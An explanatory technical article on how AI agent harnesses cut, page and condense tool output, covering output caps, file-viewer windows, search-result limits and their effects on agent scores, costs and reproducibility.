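# Observation truncation, pagination and context condensation in agent harnesses

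## What stands between a tool's output and the model?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by using tools. It opens files, runs commands, searches a code base and chooses its next step from the results. The model only reads and writes text, so a separate program, the harness (or scaffold), runs the tools and assembles every input the model reads. Most harnesses pass on only part of the text. They cut long outputs (truncation), show files and search results a page at a time (pagination), and delete or summarise the older parts of a long run's history (condensation or compaction).

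These limits determine which facts the model can see when it acts, so they can change whether it succeeds and how well it scores on a test. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. A model that scores 60% on a set of programming tasks in one harness may score differently in another.

### The agent loop

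*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the centre of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing general instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model either gives a final answer or requests a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a directory. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer.

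The text that a tool returns to the model is an observation. One cycle of reasoning, action and observation is a turn, and the full sequence of turns in one attempt at a task is a trajectory. (Bolin uses "turn" for a larger unit, everything between a user's message and the agent's final reply to it.) Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, write turn *i* as a triple of reasoning, action and observation:

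T_i = (r_i, a_i, o_i)

With no limits in force, the model's input at the start of turn *t* is then

(system prompt, task, T_1, T_2, …, T_(t−1)).

Codex sends this whole history again with every request. The model keeps no memory of the task between requests, so at each step it cannot use any line of output that is missing from the input. These limits all change the observations in the history, either before or after they enter it, and some also change the reasoning and actions recorded there.

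### Tokens, the context window and overflow

Engineers measure input length in tokens, short chunks of text that the software converts into numbers before the model processes them. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) puts 100,000 characters of tool output at roughly 25,000 tokens, or about four characters per token.

Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, counting both its input and its reply. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists what takes up this space: instructions, tool definitions, every earlier message, every tool result, and the reply under way. The Claude models on that page have windows of 200,000 or 1 million tokens. An evaluator can also set a lower limit than the model allows.

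Overflow occurs when the history no longer fits in the context window, and its effect depends on the software. If the input is too long, Anthropic's API rejects the request with the error "prompt is too long". If the input fits but the reply reaches the limit, newer Claude models stop partway through the reply. A harness can catch the problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, retries a rejected request with a smaller allowance for the reply, and compacts the conversation when it nearly fills the window.

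A harness with no such rule fails when a run outgrows the model's context window. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness that could run with or without this protection and tested it with four models. Without protection, 78.7% of runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues from GitHub, outgrew the window and ended with an error at a budget of 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, 8.7% did.

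### One test log, three places to lose a line

Suppose an agent is repairing a program and runs its test suite, which writes a 4,000-line log to a file. At 60 characters a line, the log is 240,000 characters, or about 60,000 tokens. Line 2,100 records the error that caused every test failure: the program tried to reach its database on port 5433, but the database listens on 5432. The last few hundred lines list the 150 failed tests without mentioning the port. The log is invented, but the limits below resemble real ones.

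A tool can drop text before it returns an observation. File-reading tools usually have a viewer window, which limits the number of lines returned per call. A course on building harnesses by the cloud company Vercel sets the limit at 500. When the agent opens the log, the model receives lines 1 to 500 and a note that more lines follow. Line 2,100 is on the fifth page. The agent could search for the word "error" instead, but search tools also limit their results, and the same course sets that limit at 50 matches. If 180 lines of the log contain the word and the decisive one is the 73rd match, a tool that returns the first 50 leaves it out. Vercel's version also returns the total number of matches, without which the model could treat those 50 as a complete list.

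The agent might skip the file tools and print the whole log through the command line. The tool then produces all 240,000 characters, and the harness applies its output cap. Kumar gives 100,000 characters as the default cap in SWE-agent, an open-source harness common in research. With that cap, a harness that keeps the beginning would show lines 1 to 1,666, one that keeps the end would start at about line 2,334, and one that splits the allowance between the two ends would show roughly the first 833 lines and the last 833. All three would omit line 2,100. A much tighter cap that keeps only the end, such as the 5,000 characters in Vercel's course, leaves the last 83 lines, so the model gets a list of failed tests with no cause. A well-designed harness replaces the missing text with a truncation marker, a message that something was cut, sometimes with advice on how to get it back.

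Several limits can apply to the same text. A 500-line page of this log is 30,000 characters long, so a harness that caps every tool result at 24,000 characters, like the one Fan and colleagues built, would cut the page as well.

Suppose the agent does page forward, the harness's output cap leaves the page whole, and the model reads line 2,100. The line can still disappear from the history later. Under masking, the harness replaces the body of an old observation with a placeholder but keeps the model's own reasoning and actions. Lindenbauer and colleagues give the example "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity." Twenty turns later, the input still shows that the agent read lines 2,001 to 2,500, along with whatever the model wrote about them at the time. The port numbers remain in the input only if the model wrote them down, as in "the program uses port 5433 and should use 5432". A note such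 as "found the cause, checking the configuration" leaves them out.

Summarisation goes further and replaces whole turns, including their reasoning, with a model-written summary. That summary might keep both port numbers or say only that the tests fail because of a database problem. Anthropic's post *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that overly aggressive compaction can drop a detail whose importance becomes clear only later.

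### Can the model get the line back?

The answer depends on what the harness kept and on what the model has already read.

In the paging case, the full log is still on disk. The model doesn't initially see lines 501 to 4,000, but it can get the next page with one more call. This takes an extra turn, and the model must have some reason to look. Anthropic's post recommends this approach for large data. The agent keeps a file's path and reads parts of the file with commands such as *head* and *tail*, which print its start or end.

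If the agent ran the tests straight from the command line, the harness cut the output and nobody saved a copy, the middle of the log is lost. The agent can run the tests again, but that may take a long time, and a test that fails only now and then may pass the second time. The model may therefore finish the task without the error ever appearing in its context.

With masking or summarisation, the model has already read the line and had the chance to act on it or write it down. It may also still be able to retrieve the original. Fan and colleagues saved each removed observation in two of their set-ups and gave the model a tool to fetch it by number, but in 36 of the 64 settings with that tool, no model used it. The agent can also reread the file on disk if it has not overwritten that file with the log of a later test run.

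These differences affect how to interpret a failed run, though a pass-or-fail score records all of them as zero. If the harness removed the decisive line before the model saw it, the failure is weak evidence about the model's skill at diagnosing errors. If the line was on another page of the output, the run partly tested whether the model would look for it. If the line was in context but later removed, the run tested how well the model's own notes, or someone else's summary, replaced it.

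### Why harnesses have limits at all

The model's context window is finite. A 60,000-token log does not fit in a 32,000-token window and takes up almost half of a 128,000-token one. It fits easily in a million-token window, but an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a run, and their outputs accumulate.

Cost is another reason, because the harness resends the history on every turn and the user pays for each token every time it is sent. Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching, which lets them reuse the computation for the part of the input that has not changed since the last request and charge less for it. In Kumar's worked example, new input costs $3.00 per million tokens and cached input $0.30. At those prices, reading the full log once as new text costs 18 cents and reading it fifty more times from the cache costs 90 cents, for a total of $1.08. With a cap that lets 25,000 tokens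 through, the total is 45 cents. Without caching, the full log would cost $9.18. As Bolin explains, the cache works only while the earlier part of the prompt stays exactly the same, so a harness that edits old text to save tokens loses some of the discount.

The length of an input also affects how well a model uses it. Anthropic uses the term "context rot" for a decline in accurate recall as the input grows, and says that it appears in all models, though it is milder in some. This is partly because the transformer, the design that underlies these models, relates every token to every other one, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs and the model has to spread its attention over all of them. Lindenbauer and colleagues describe a related problem, "lost in the middle", which is the tendency of models to miss relevant information deep inside a long input. Line 2,100 of the 4,000-line log is in that position.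 Passing on the entire log might therefore help less than hoped, and a limit that removes irrelevant text could even raise the success rate.

The giant test logs often used as examples in this literature are not typical observations. Kumar examined 600 published trajectories from two harnesses and two models. The median observation had between 118 and 286 tokens, depending on the harness and model, and large logs appeared only around the 99th percentile. Truncation markers appeared in only 518 of 56,164 observations (0.92%), but these were spread over 367 of the 600 trajectories (about 61%). The true share of affected trajectories may be higher, because the collection left out runs that hit their turn limit, and an agent stuck re-reading a huge log is likely to hit it.

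Small observations can also fill the context window together, even when no single output is oversized. In Lindenbauer and colleagues' preliminary experiments on 50 tasks, observations made up around 84% of the tokens in an average SWE-agent turn. Kumar attributes 66% to 74% of the growth in the history to observations. Masking or summarisation can therefore change a run even if no output was long enough to be truncated by a cap.

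### Two questions about any agent score

Anyone who compares agent scores needs to know how much these limits change success, and which of them the evaluator must record for others to reproduce the result. Both questions are hard to answer. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), of Google, write in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* that developers who run the common benchmarks often see a score change by a few percentage points without knowing why.

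*Harness or Model?* (2026) tested whether the output cap explained a difference between harnesses by lowering the cap from 100,000 bytes to 30,000 on 12 programming tasks. Costs and token counts barely changed, and an earlier version of the paper concluded that truncation was not the cause. The paper later withdrew that conclusion, in part because the logs had kept only a 2,000-character preview of each tool result, which made it impossible to tell whether the lower cap had ever cut anything.

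## How do caps on tool output work, and what do agents do when one cuts?

Two output caps set to the same number can give the model very different text, because they may count different units, keep different parts of the output and handle the rest differently.

A cap normally shortens a tool result only once. Pydantic's guide *Tool Output Limits* describes one component of a Python toolkit for building agents. The component shortens a result before it enters the history, and the shortened text stays the same for the rest of the run, so the cap doesn't disturb the prompt cache the way later edits to the history do.

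### What the cap counts

Harnesses cap tool output by characters, bytes, lines or tokens. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three, so a 30,000-byte cap passes 30,000 English letters but only about 10,000 Chinese characters. A byte cap can also split a character and leave an unreadable fragment. The small coding agent documented in *Bash tool runtime* avoids this by cutting only at a character boundary.

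A line limit suits logs and source code, but a line can be any length. Princeton NLP's documentation for SWE-agent describes an early version that counted lines. The 4,000-line test log would exceed almost any sensible line limit, but the same 240,000 characters would pass uncut if a web service returned them as a single line of JSON.

The context window is measured in tokens, but an exact count requires the model's own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Kumar estimates that using another model's tokenizer can shift the count by 10–20%. Pydantic's component counts characters by default. A developer can switch it to tokens, which it estimates at four characters each unless the developer supplies a tokenizer. It can also remove the invisible codes that colour terminal text before measuring, because in a coloured test log they would count towards the cap.

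In November 2025, *Add the utility to truncate by tokens* (Ibrahim, 2025) made tokens the main unit for Codex's cap on tool output and let the truncation rule depend on the model family. The note with the code lists the next steps as removing an older function that budgets by lines and bytes, and allowing the model to override its token budget. Two models in the same version of Codex may therefore receive different amounts of the same log, so a comparison that changes only the model's name can also change the cap.

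### Which part survives

The harness can keep the beginning of the text, the end, or some of each. Pydantic keeps both ends by default. It recommends keeping the beginning for headers and schemas (descriptions of how data is organised), and the end for build and test output, where errors tend to come last. A developer can set a different rule for each tool, such as keeping the beginning for file reads and the end for shell commands.

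Simple arithmetic shows what each choice risks. Suppose an output has *L* characters, and the line the agent needs runs from character *a* + 1 to character *b*. Ignoring the marker's own length, the smallest cap that keeps the line whole is

- *b*, if the harness keeps the beginning;
- *L* − *a*, if it keeps the end;
- 2 × min(*b*, *L* − *a*), if it divides the allowance equally between the two.

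In the test log, *L* is 240,000 and every line has 60 characters. The decisive line is line 2,100, and the table also gives results for a line near each end.

| Line the agent needs | Cap needed, keeping the beginning | Cap needed, keeping the end | Cap needed, keeping both ends |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Line 20 | 1,200 | 238,860 | 2,400 |
| Line 2,100 | 126,000 | 114,060 | 228,120 |
| Line 3,950 | 237,000 | 3,060 | 6,120 |

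When the error is near one end of the log, keeping both ends takes twice the allowance of keeping only the correct end, but far less than keeping only the wrong one. For a line near the middle, such as line 2,100, keeping both ends needs the largest allowance of the three rules, because it would have to pass 95% of the log. All three rules would need more than SWE-agent's default of 100,000 characters to include that line.

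A harness can also check the text before choosing which parts to keep. A change to the open-source agent OpenClaw, *feat(tool-truncation): use head+tail strategy to preserve errors during truncation*, makes it search roughly the last 2,000 characters for words such as "error", "failed" and "traceback", and for signs that the text is JSON. If it finds either, it keeps the end as well as the beginning. But error words can mark a fault's symptoms as well as its cause. In the test log, the last 2,000 characters are about 33 lines from the list of failed tests, so the check would find "failed" and save the list, and line 2,100 would still be missing.

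Truncation can also cut off a JSON document's closing brackets, leaving invalid JSON that a program can't parse. Pydantic therefore prefers to save structured results whole or summarise them.

### Markers and saved copies

The truncation marker is the model's only direct evidence that text is missing. A bare marker shows only that something was cut. Hematite, a small agent project whose truncation code follows a pattern from Codex, keeps both ends of the output and puts the total number of lines at the top, so the model can tell whether 83 visible lines are most of a 90-line output or a small part of a 4,000-line one. Other markers include a suggestion to search the file or request a narrower range, which helps only if the missing text still exists somewhere.

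By default, when a tool result reaches 10,000 characters, Pydantic's component saves the full text to a file and gives the model a preview and a handle, which is a short reference to the saved copy. For structured data, it adds a one-line outline. The model can then call a separate tool to read lines from the start, the end or a chosen line, or to search for an exact string. If the component can't write the file, it truncates the result as usual.

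With the test log, the model would see the preview and could search the saved copy for "error". If it did, and the search returned enough matches, it could reach line 2,100 in a call or two. The retrieval tool has its own limits, but Pydantic exempts the tool's results from the output cap. Otherwise, a long page from a saved file could end up in another saved file.

A saved copy isn't always easy to read in pages. Pydantic stores structured results as compact JSON by default, which puts everything on one line, but the retrieval tool divides pages by line. The first page therefore holds the whole result, and the second is empty. A developer can avoid this with a setting that puts each record on its own line.

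Claude Code writes a command's output to a file while the command runs, and stops the command if the output passes 5 GB. It then reads back up to 30,000 characters by default, according to Anthropic. If Claude Code counts the command as successful but the output is too long to include directly, the model gets a file path and a preview. If the command failed, the model gets an excerpt from the text that Claude Code read back.

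Claude Code determines whether a command succeeded from its exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, normally zero for success. A test suite with failing tests usually returns another number, so if the agent runs the tests directly, Claude Code treats the log as the output of a failed command. If the agent saves the log and prints it with *cat*, a command that displays a file, the exit code is zero and the agent receives a file path and a preview of the same 240,000 characters.

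The rule has exceptions. Claude Code accepts an exit code of 1 from *grep*, where it means no match was found, and from *diff*, where it means the files differ. It treats the same code from *cmp*, another comparison tool, as a failure, so the choice between *diff* and *cmp* can change how much the model reads.

The setting behind the 30,000-character limit, BASH_MAX_OUTPUT_LENGTH, has changed meaning. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* described it as the number of characters allowed before Claude Code cut out the middle of the output. By September 2026, Anthropic's *Environment variables* defined it as the number of characters Claude Code reads back from the file. A newer setting, bashOutputMaxChars, overrides it. An evaluator who copies the old value into a current version will therefore apply a different rule.

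### Summarising one output instead of cutting it

Early versions of SWE-agent could have a language model summarise a long output for the agent. By default, this was the same model the agent used. It received the long output, the agent's latest action and some background on the problem, and the harness added a warning that the text was a summary. Pydantic offers a similar option. A summary can keep a fact from the middle of a log that a cut at a fixed position might remove, but it requires another model call.

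Kumar worked out when that call pays for itself if a cheaper model writes the summary. Suppose the tool returns *r* tokens at turn *j* of a run with *T* turns, and the summary has *s* tokens. The saving comes from the tokens that the main model no longer rereads on each remaining turn. Leaving out the short instructions to the summariser, the call saves money when

(*T* − *j*) × (*r* − *s*) × *p*_cache > *p*_in × *r* + *p*_out × *s*

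Here *p*_cache is the main model's price for cached input, and *p*_in and *p*_out are the cheaper model's prices for input and output. As the summary becomes very short, the condition reduces to

*T* − *j* > *p*_in / *p*_cache

The size of the original output affects how much money the summary saves, but hardly matters to whether it saves any. With Kumar's example prices of $0.15 and $0.30 per million tokens, the price ratio is 0.5, so one remaining turn is enough for the summary to save money.

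If the cheaper model condenses the 60,000-token log into a 3,000-token summary, reading the log costs 0.9 cents and writing the summary costs extra. The main model then saves 1.7 cents on every later turn, so the saving is clear over a long run.

Cutting an output saves about as much as summarising it and needs no extra call. Kumar recalculated the cost of 600 existing trajectories under both methods, using thresholds from 200 to 5,000 tokens for shortening an output. Across twenty combinations of threshold, harness and model, cutting matched summarising or was cheaper by at most 0.17 percentage points. Both saved 11–19% when they shortened nearly every output. When they shortened only the largest ones, the savings approached zero, and in two of the four groups of runs the cost went up. Large outputs were rare, and some came so late that few turns remained to recover the cost of the call.

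No agent ran again with the shortened text, so these results cannot show whether an agent would have solved more tasks with a summary than with truncated output.

### When several caps act on the same output

Many agents get some of their tools from separate servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. The tool can shorten its result, the server can shorten it again, and the harness then applies its own rule to what it receives. Ibrahim's change to Codex covered the harness's rule, since it applied first to command execution and the part of Codex that mainly handles MCP results.

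Two caps that are each reasonable can together leave the model with neither the beginning nor the end of a log. If an MCP server keeps the first 50,000 characters of the test log and the harness keeps the last 5,000 characters of what it receives, the model gets roughly lines 751 to 833.

Markers can disappear in the same way. Suppose the server keeps the first 50,000 characters of a 240,000-character output and puts its marker at the end. If the harness then keeps the first 30,000 characters of that, the second cut removes the server's marker. A harness that reports only the size of its own cut will report about 20,000 missing characters instead of 210,000.

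Claude Code has two limits inside one tool. The first sets how much text it reads back from the file, and the second sets how much of a successful result it includes in the model's input. A user can raise the first from 30,000 to 150,000 characters with BASH_MAX_OUTPUT_LENGTH, but this doesn't change the second, so the model still receives a long successful result as a file path and a preview. The newer setting raises both limits, up to 128,000 characters. Anthropic has also added a separate limit for hooks, which are scripts that a user attaches to events in Claude Code. When a hook's output exceeds 50K, the model again gets a file path and a preview.

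### Documented limits

The table lists limits from several harnesses, or the documented rule or sample value where a project sets no fixed default. The row for deepagents, an open-source harness that works with models from several companies, comes from the experiment at the end of the previous section.

| Harness | Date or version | Limit on one output | What the model gets above the limit | Source |
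|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, early version | Undated | A line count set by the user | A summary and a warning | Princeton NLP |
| SWE-agent | 2026 | 100,000 characters | Shortened text | Kumar |
| Claude Code | August 2025 | A character count set by the user or by default | Text with the middle removed | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | September 2026 | 30,000 characters read back, adjustable to 150,000 | A path and preview, or an excerpt after a failure | Anthropic |
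| Codex CLI | Sample file for GPT-5.5 | Depends on the model; 12,000 tokens in the sample | Shortened text | OpenAI |
| deepagents | 0.7.4, August 2026 | 100,000 bytes | Shortened text | *Harness or Model?* |
| Pydantic's toolkit | 0.x releases | 10,000 characters | A preview and a handle to the saved copy | Pydantic |
| Agent in *Bash tool runtime* | Undated | 50 KB | The end, with the full text in a file if one is available | *Bash tool runtime* |
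| Vercel's course harness | Undated | 5,000 characters | The end and a marker | Vercel |

OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* for Codex includes a line that sets the limit to 12,000 tokens, but the line is disabled. Unless a user enables it, Codex uses the default for the model or preset. OpenAI describes the number as the tokens "stored per tool output", so it limits how much of each output remains in the history.

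The limits in the table run from 5,000 to 100,000 characters, counting 12,000 tokens as about 48,000 characters (four per token). The smallest limit would keep about 2% of the test log and the largest about 42%. Claude Code's 30,000-character limit isn't directly comparable with the others, because the model may see only a preview of the text that Claude Code reads back.

### How often does a cap remove anything?

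A twentyfold difference matters only if outputs are long enough to reach the limits. The most detailed data here come from Kumar's 600 trajectories, drawn from Open-SWE-Traces, a public collection of 207,489 coding runs on tasks in nine programming languages. Kumar used two harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands, and two models, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and MiniMax-M2.5, and took the first 150 runs in the file for each combination, so the sample is not random.

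The 90th percentile of observation size was between 749 and 1,258 tokens, depending on the group, or very roughly 3,000 to 5,000 characters. So even the 5,000-character limit in Vercel's course would leave about nine in ten of these observations whole. The largest observation in each group had between 12,854 and 33,494 tokens.

Kumar attributes SWE-agent's small observations to the design of its tools rather than to its cap on output. SWE-agent gives the model purpose-built commands for jobs such as viewing part of a file or listing search results, and each returns a few hundred tokens. The cap is about 25,000 tokens, more than 200 times the median of 118 tokens in one of the SWE-agent groups, so it can trim only the extreme cases.

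Edits also produced more text than commands and file reads. After an edit, the tool repeats the changed part of the file, and these observations averaged 787 tokens, compared with 294 for reads and commands combined. Edits made up 29.9% of turns but 51.8% of all observation tokens. A very tight cap would therefore hide from the agent much of the code it had just changed, which it probably still needs to see.

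The 518 truncation markers affected fewer than 1% of observations but about 61% of runs. The two figures fit together because the runs were long, with about 94 observations each. If every observation had the same independent chance of a cut, the share of runs with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 518/56,164)^94 ≈ 58%

That is close to the actual share, so a limit that rarely cuts any given observation can still affect most runs. A limit's exposure is the share of runs in which it removed something.

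The 61% exposure figure includes other limits besides the 100,000-character cap. Kumar searched for both harnesses' truncation messages and did not report separate counts for each limit. Many of the messages included advice to search with *grep -n*, which suits a file-reading tool better than a general limit on command output, so tighter limits inside individual tools probably account for a good part of the 518.

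The collection excludes runs that hit their turn limit, runs that the harness stopped early, runs that produced no changes to the code and runs that altered the tests. It therefore has no runs in which an agent never found the error and submitted nothing. Kumar gives no upper bound on how far the missing runs could distort the distribution of observation sizes.

### What agents do after a cut

Kumar also classified the agent's next action after each marker as narrowing the request, repeating the same command, ending the run or none of these.

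In 468 of the 518 cases, the truncation marker came with advice on how to recover the text. Agents narrowed the request in their next action in 76.9% of these cases (about 360). One agent ended its run. The other 50 markers came without advice, and agents narrowed the request after 44.0% of them (22). No agent repeated the identical command.

The agents clearly noticed the markers and often acted on them. It is less certain how much the advice itself contributed, because it wasn't assigned at random. The wording depended on which tool or harness made the cut, and therefore on what kind of text was missing. Agents may simply search more often after a source file is cut than after a command's output is cut. The group without advice is also small, with only 50 cases. If those cases were independent, a 95% interval for the group's narrowing rate would run from about 31% to 58%, which is still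 well below 76.9%. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but differences between the situations plausibly could.

An agent that narrows its request may still not find the missing text. Kumar did not check whether the next observation contained that text or whether the agent went on to solve the task. Some agents that did not narrow their request may already have seen what they needed.

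With the test log, a sensible next step can succeed under one cap and fail under another. Suppose the agent reads a marker that recommends *grep -n* and searches the saved log for "error". The search returns 180 lines, and the 73rd is the decisive port error. With line numbers, the result is about 11,700 characters long, so SWE-agent's 100,000-character cap passes all of it and the model sees the port error. A 5,000-character cap that keeps the end passes only about the last 76 matches, which removes the 73rd again. Kumar's method would count both cases as a narrowed request.

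### An attempt to test the cap itself

Measuring how a cap affects the number of tasks agents solve requires an experiment that changes only the cap, because observing agents after a cut doesn't show what they would have solved without it. *Harness or Model?* came close with a probe that compared caps of 100,000 and 30,000 bytes on 12 tasks, run in deepagents with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

With the lower limit, the average cost of a run fell from $3.68 by $0.25 for Opus 4.8 (95% interval −$0.70 to +$0.22) and rose from $2.13 by $0.30 for GPT-5.5 (95% interval −$0.43 to +$1.13). The GPT-5.5 interval ranges from a 20% saving to a 53% increase. These results are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

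The first version of the paper had relied partly on another number. The share of input that came from the prompt cache stayed at 48% under both limits, which seemed to show that the cap made no difference. In fact the accounting software had counted cached tokens twice. If the true share is *c*, double counting turns it into roughly

*c* / (1 + *c*)

The reported figure can never exceed 50%. A true share of 92% becomes 48%, and a true share of 98% becomes 49%, so the reported figure would have barely changed even if the true share had moved by several points.

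The low-cap runs also differed from the main study in ways other than the cap. They took place on a different day, with eight running in parallel instead of twelve and one attempt per task instead of two.

The most basic problem is that nobody can tell whether the lower cap shortened any of the 2,664 tool results from those runs, because the logs kept only 2,000-character previews. The revised paper calls the probe an inconclusive pilot and says future tests of a cap should record when it shortens a result.

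Even with better logs, the experiment would have been small because the cap affected few results. In Kumar's runs, the 90th percentile of tool result length was at most about 5,000 characters, so a 30,000-byte cap would have affected far fewer than one result in ten. If the cap affected one in a hundred results in the probe, that would be about 27 results across 24 runs. Kumar's runs are only a rough guide, since the probe used a different harness and different models.

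A low exposure also dilutes any effect on success. If a lower cap changes the outcome only in the runs where it cuts something, then

change in overall success = exposure × change in success among the exposed runs

If the lower cap removes text in 30% of runs and reduces success in those runs by 10 percentage points, overall success falls by 3 points. With 12 tasks and one run each, a single extra failure moves the score by 8.3 points, so the test is too small to detect a 3-point change. An experimenter would need many more runs, or tasks chosen for their long outputs. The cap would cut text in more runs of those tasks, making an effect easier to detect, but the result would overstate how much the cap matters in ordinary work, where most outputs are short.

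## What do file-viewer windows and search-result caps change?

An agent can usually still retrieve the text that a viewer window or search-result cap leaves out. The effect of these limits therefore depends on how many extra calls the agent needs and whether it makes them.

### Reading a file in pages

A paged file reader needs an offset (the line to start from) and a limit (the number of lines to return). The file-reading tool in Fan and colleagues' harness starts at line 1 and returns up to 2,000 lines unless the model sets other values. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a viewer that stores its position instead. The agent opens a file, sees up to 100 lines, then scrolls up or down or jumps to a line with *goto*.

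SWE-agent's viewer prints the file's path and total length above the page, along with the number of lines above and below the window. On the second page of a 1,200-line file, the model would read that 100 lines lie above and 1,000 below.

Each line also carries its number, which the model can copy into its next command, such as SWE-agent's edit command, which replaces a range of lines by number. Yang and colleagues argue that paging with ordinary shell commands is harder for a model because it has to work out new start and end lines for every page. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes errors a model made when it had to count lines itself. IBM's Granite 4 Small had to retrieve seven specific lines from a file. In 24 of 30 attempts, it read the lines one at a time and succeeded. In the other six, it read one long range, such as lines 7 to 104, and tried to pick out the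 lines by counting. All six failed, and in four only the first line was right.

With a window of *w* lines, reading a file of *L* lines takes *L*/*w* calls, rounded up. A 1,200-line file takes twelve calls at 100 lines and one at 2,000. The table also covers an agent that scrolls from the top and stops at the line it needs, here line 250.

| Viewer window | Calls to read the whole file | Calls to reach line 250 | Lines read by then |
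|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 lines | 40 | 9 | 270 |
| 100 lines | 12 | 3 | 300 |
| 200 lines | 6 | 2 | 400 |
| 2,000 lines | 1 | 1 | 1,200 |

Suppose an agent reads a 1,200-line file at 10 tokens per line, the history already holds 20,000 tokens, and every call adds another 100 tokens of reasoning and headers. With the 2,000-line window, the model makes one call, which takes 20,000 input tokens, and the history grows by 12,100. With the 100-line window, it makes twelve calls, and the harness resends the growing history each time. Those calls take 312,600 input tokens in total, and the history grows by 13,200. Prompt caching makes most of the repeated tokens cheaper, but all twelve turns still count against any turn limit.

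If the agent can stop at line 250, the small window adds 3,300 tokens to the history instead of 12,100. The two extra calls use 43,300 input tokens, but each later turn uses 8,800 fewer, so the small window uses fewer tokens overall after five more turns. If the agent already knows the line number, it can jump there and add only 1,100 tokens.

Agents often know which line to start reading from because they search first. *Fetch-then-Explore* (2026) tested agents that save web pages to local files, search them with *grep* and then read parts of them. On one benchmark, about three-quarters of the strongest model's reads that specified an offset started at line 118 or later. The paper attributes these starting points to the line numbers in the search results.

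Other harness rules can change how useful it is to page through a file. SWE-agent keeps only the last five observations in full, so an agent that scrolls through all twelve pages ends with only lines 701 to 1,200 in context, and it can never see more than 500 lines through the viewer at once. Fan and colleagues' harness allows up to eight read-only calls in a single turn, so twelve pages could take two turns. But its editing tools accept a file only after the model has requested all of it in one call, so an agent that has read every line across twelve pages still can't use those tools to change the file.

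At 40 characters a line, the same harness's 24,000-character output cap allows only 600 lines, well short of the 2,000-line window. Under the documented rules, a single call for the whole 1,200-line file would let the model edit it, even though the model had received only about half of the text.

### When a search has more matches than the cap

Suppose an agent searches a code base for a common function name that has 300 matches, but the tool returns at most 50 per call. The agent needs six calls to see them all if the tool supports paging, and otherwise has to write a narrower query.

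SWE-agent's search commands also have a limit of 50 results, but when a search exceeds it, they show no matches and prompt the agent for a more specific query. This keeps the history short but uses a turn without returning any code, a trade-off that Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

A tool can also group matches by file. SWE-agent's directory search lists each file with its number of matches, so 300 matches in 20 files take 20 lines. The agent then has to choose which file to open without seeing the matching code.

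When a search tool returns only the first 50 of 300 matches, their order determines which ones the agent sees. If the order is random and only one match is useful, the agent has a 50/300, or about 17%, chance of seeing it. With five useful matches, the chance of seeing at least one is about 60%.

*Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) reports that the usual command-line searches go through folders in alphabetical order and do not rank files by relevance. If the function name appears 60 times in a folder called *docs*, those matches fill a 50-result list before the search reaches *src*, where the code is. Running the same search again gives the same 50 matches.

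Petrova and colleagues compared ways of ordering search results on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For each task, they listed up to 50 candidate files by searching for words from the issue, then checked where the file that the human programmer had changed appeared in the list. That file came first in 24.2% of tasks in *grep*'s own order, hardly better than the 22.6% in a random order. Sorting by the words that a file's path shared with the issue raised this to 35.0%, but adding signals such as a file's age and folder depth lowered it to 30.2%.

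Petrova and colleagues then gave five models the issue text and a list of candidate files for 100 tasks, and asked each model to name the right file. The better ordering raised the share of lists with the right file at the top from 50% to at least 70%. The models' accuracy changed by between −2.8 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. They conclude that the file's presence in the returned text matters, but its rank there does not.

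The experiment is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks. The models had instructions to ignore the list's order, so an agent without those instructions might behave differently. All 100 tasks had the right file among the candidates, and 56 had five or fewer. The models only had to name a file, and the experiment didn't test whether they could then fix the bug.

Order still matters when it changes which files a cap keeps. The candidate list contained the right file in 279 of the 500 tasks. A cap of ten results would have kept it in 86.0% of those tasks with *grep*'s order and 93.2% with the best keyword ordering. The file was missing from the list in the other 221 tasks. Petrova and colleagues attribute this to the search terms, but 136 of the 500 lists had reached the 50-file limit, so that limit may also have excluded some of the missing files.

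Better retrieval can make a larger difference than reordering the same list. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) tested a coding agent with and without an index of the code's structure. With the index, a file the agent needed appeared in the top five results in 84.5% of runs, up from 44.3%, and came first in 77.4%, up from 33.3%. These figures measure only where files ranked in the results, not how many more bugs the agent fixed.

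### The SWE-agent experiments of 2024

Yang and colleagues tested both limits by changing one part of SWE-agent at a time, leaving the rest at its default, and counting the tasks it solved. They used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from November 2023, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug-fixing tasks from Python projects.

| Part changed | Setting | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---:|
| File viewer | 30 lines | 14.3% |
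| File viewer | 100 lines (default) | 18.0% |
| File viewer | Whole file | 12.7% |
| Search | Summarised list (default) | 18.0% |
| Search | One result at a time | 12.0% |
| Search | No special search tools | 15.7% |

Yang and colleagues explain the whole-file result by saying that most of a file is usually irrelevant to the bug and can distract the model. SWE-agent's viewer also shows the file again after every edit, so if the window covers the whole file, each edit to a 1,200-line file presumably adds another 12,000 tokens.

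The SWE-agent paper says less about why a 30-line window was too small, but its design principles suggest a reason. It argues that an interface should let an agent make real progress in one step, and a small window spreads one piece of reading over several turns. A small window can also show only part of a function, so the model may edit code without seeing the lines that depend on it.

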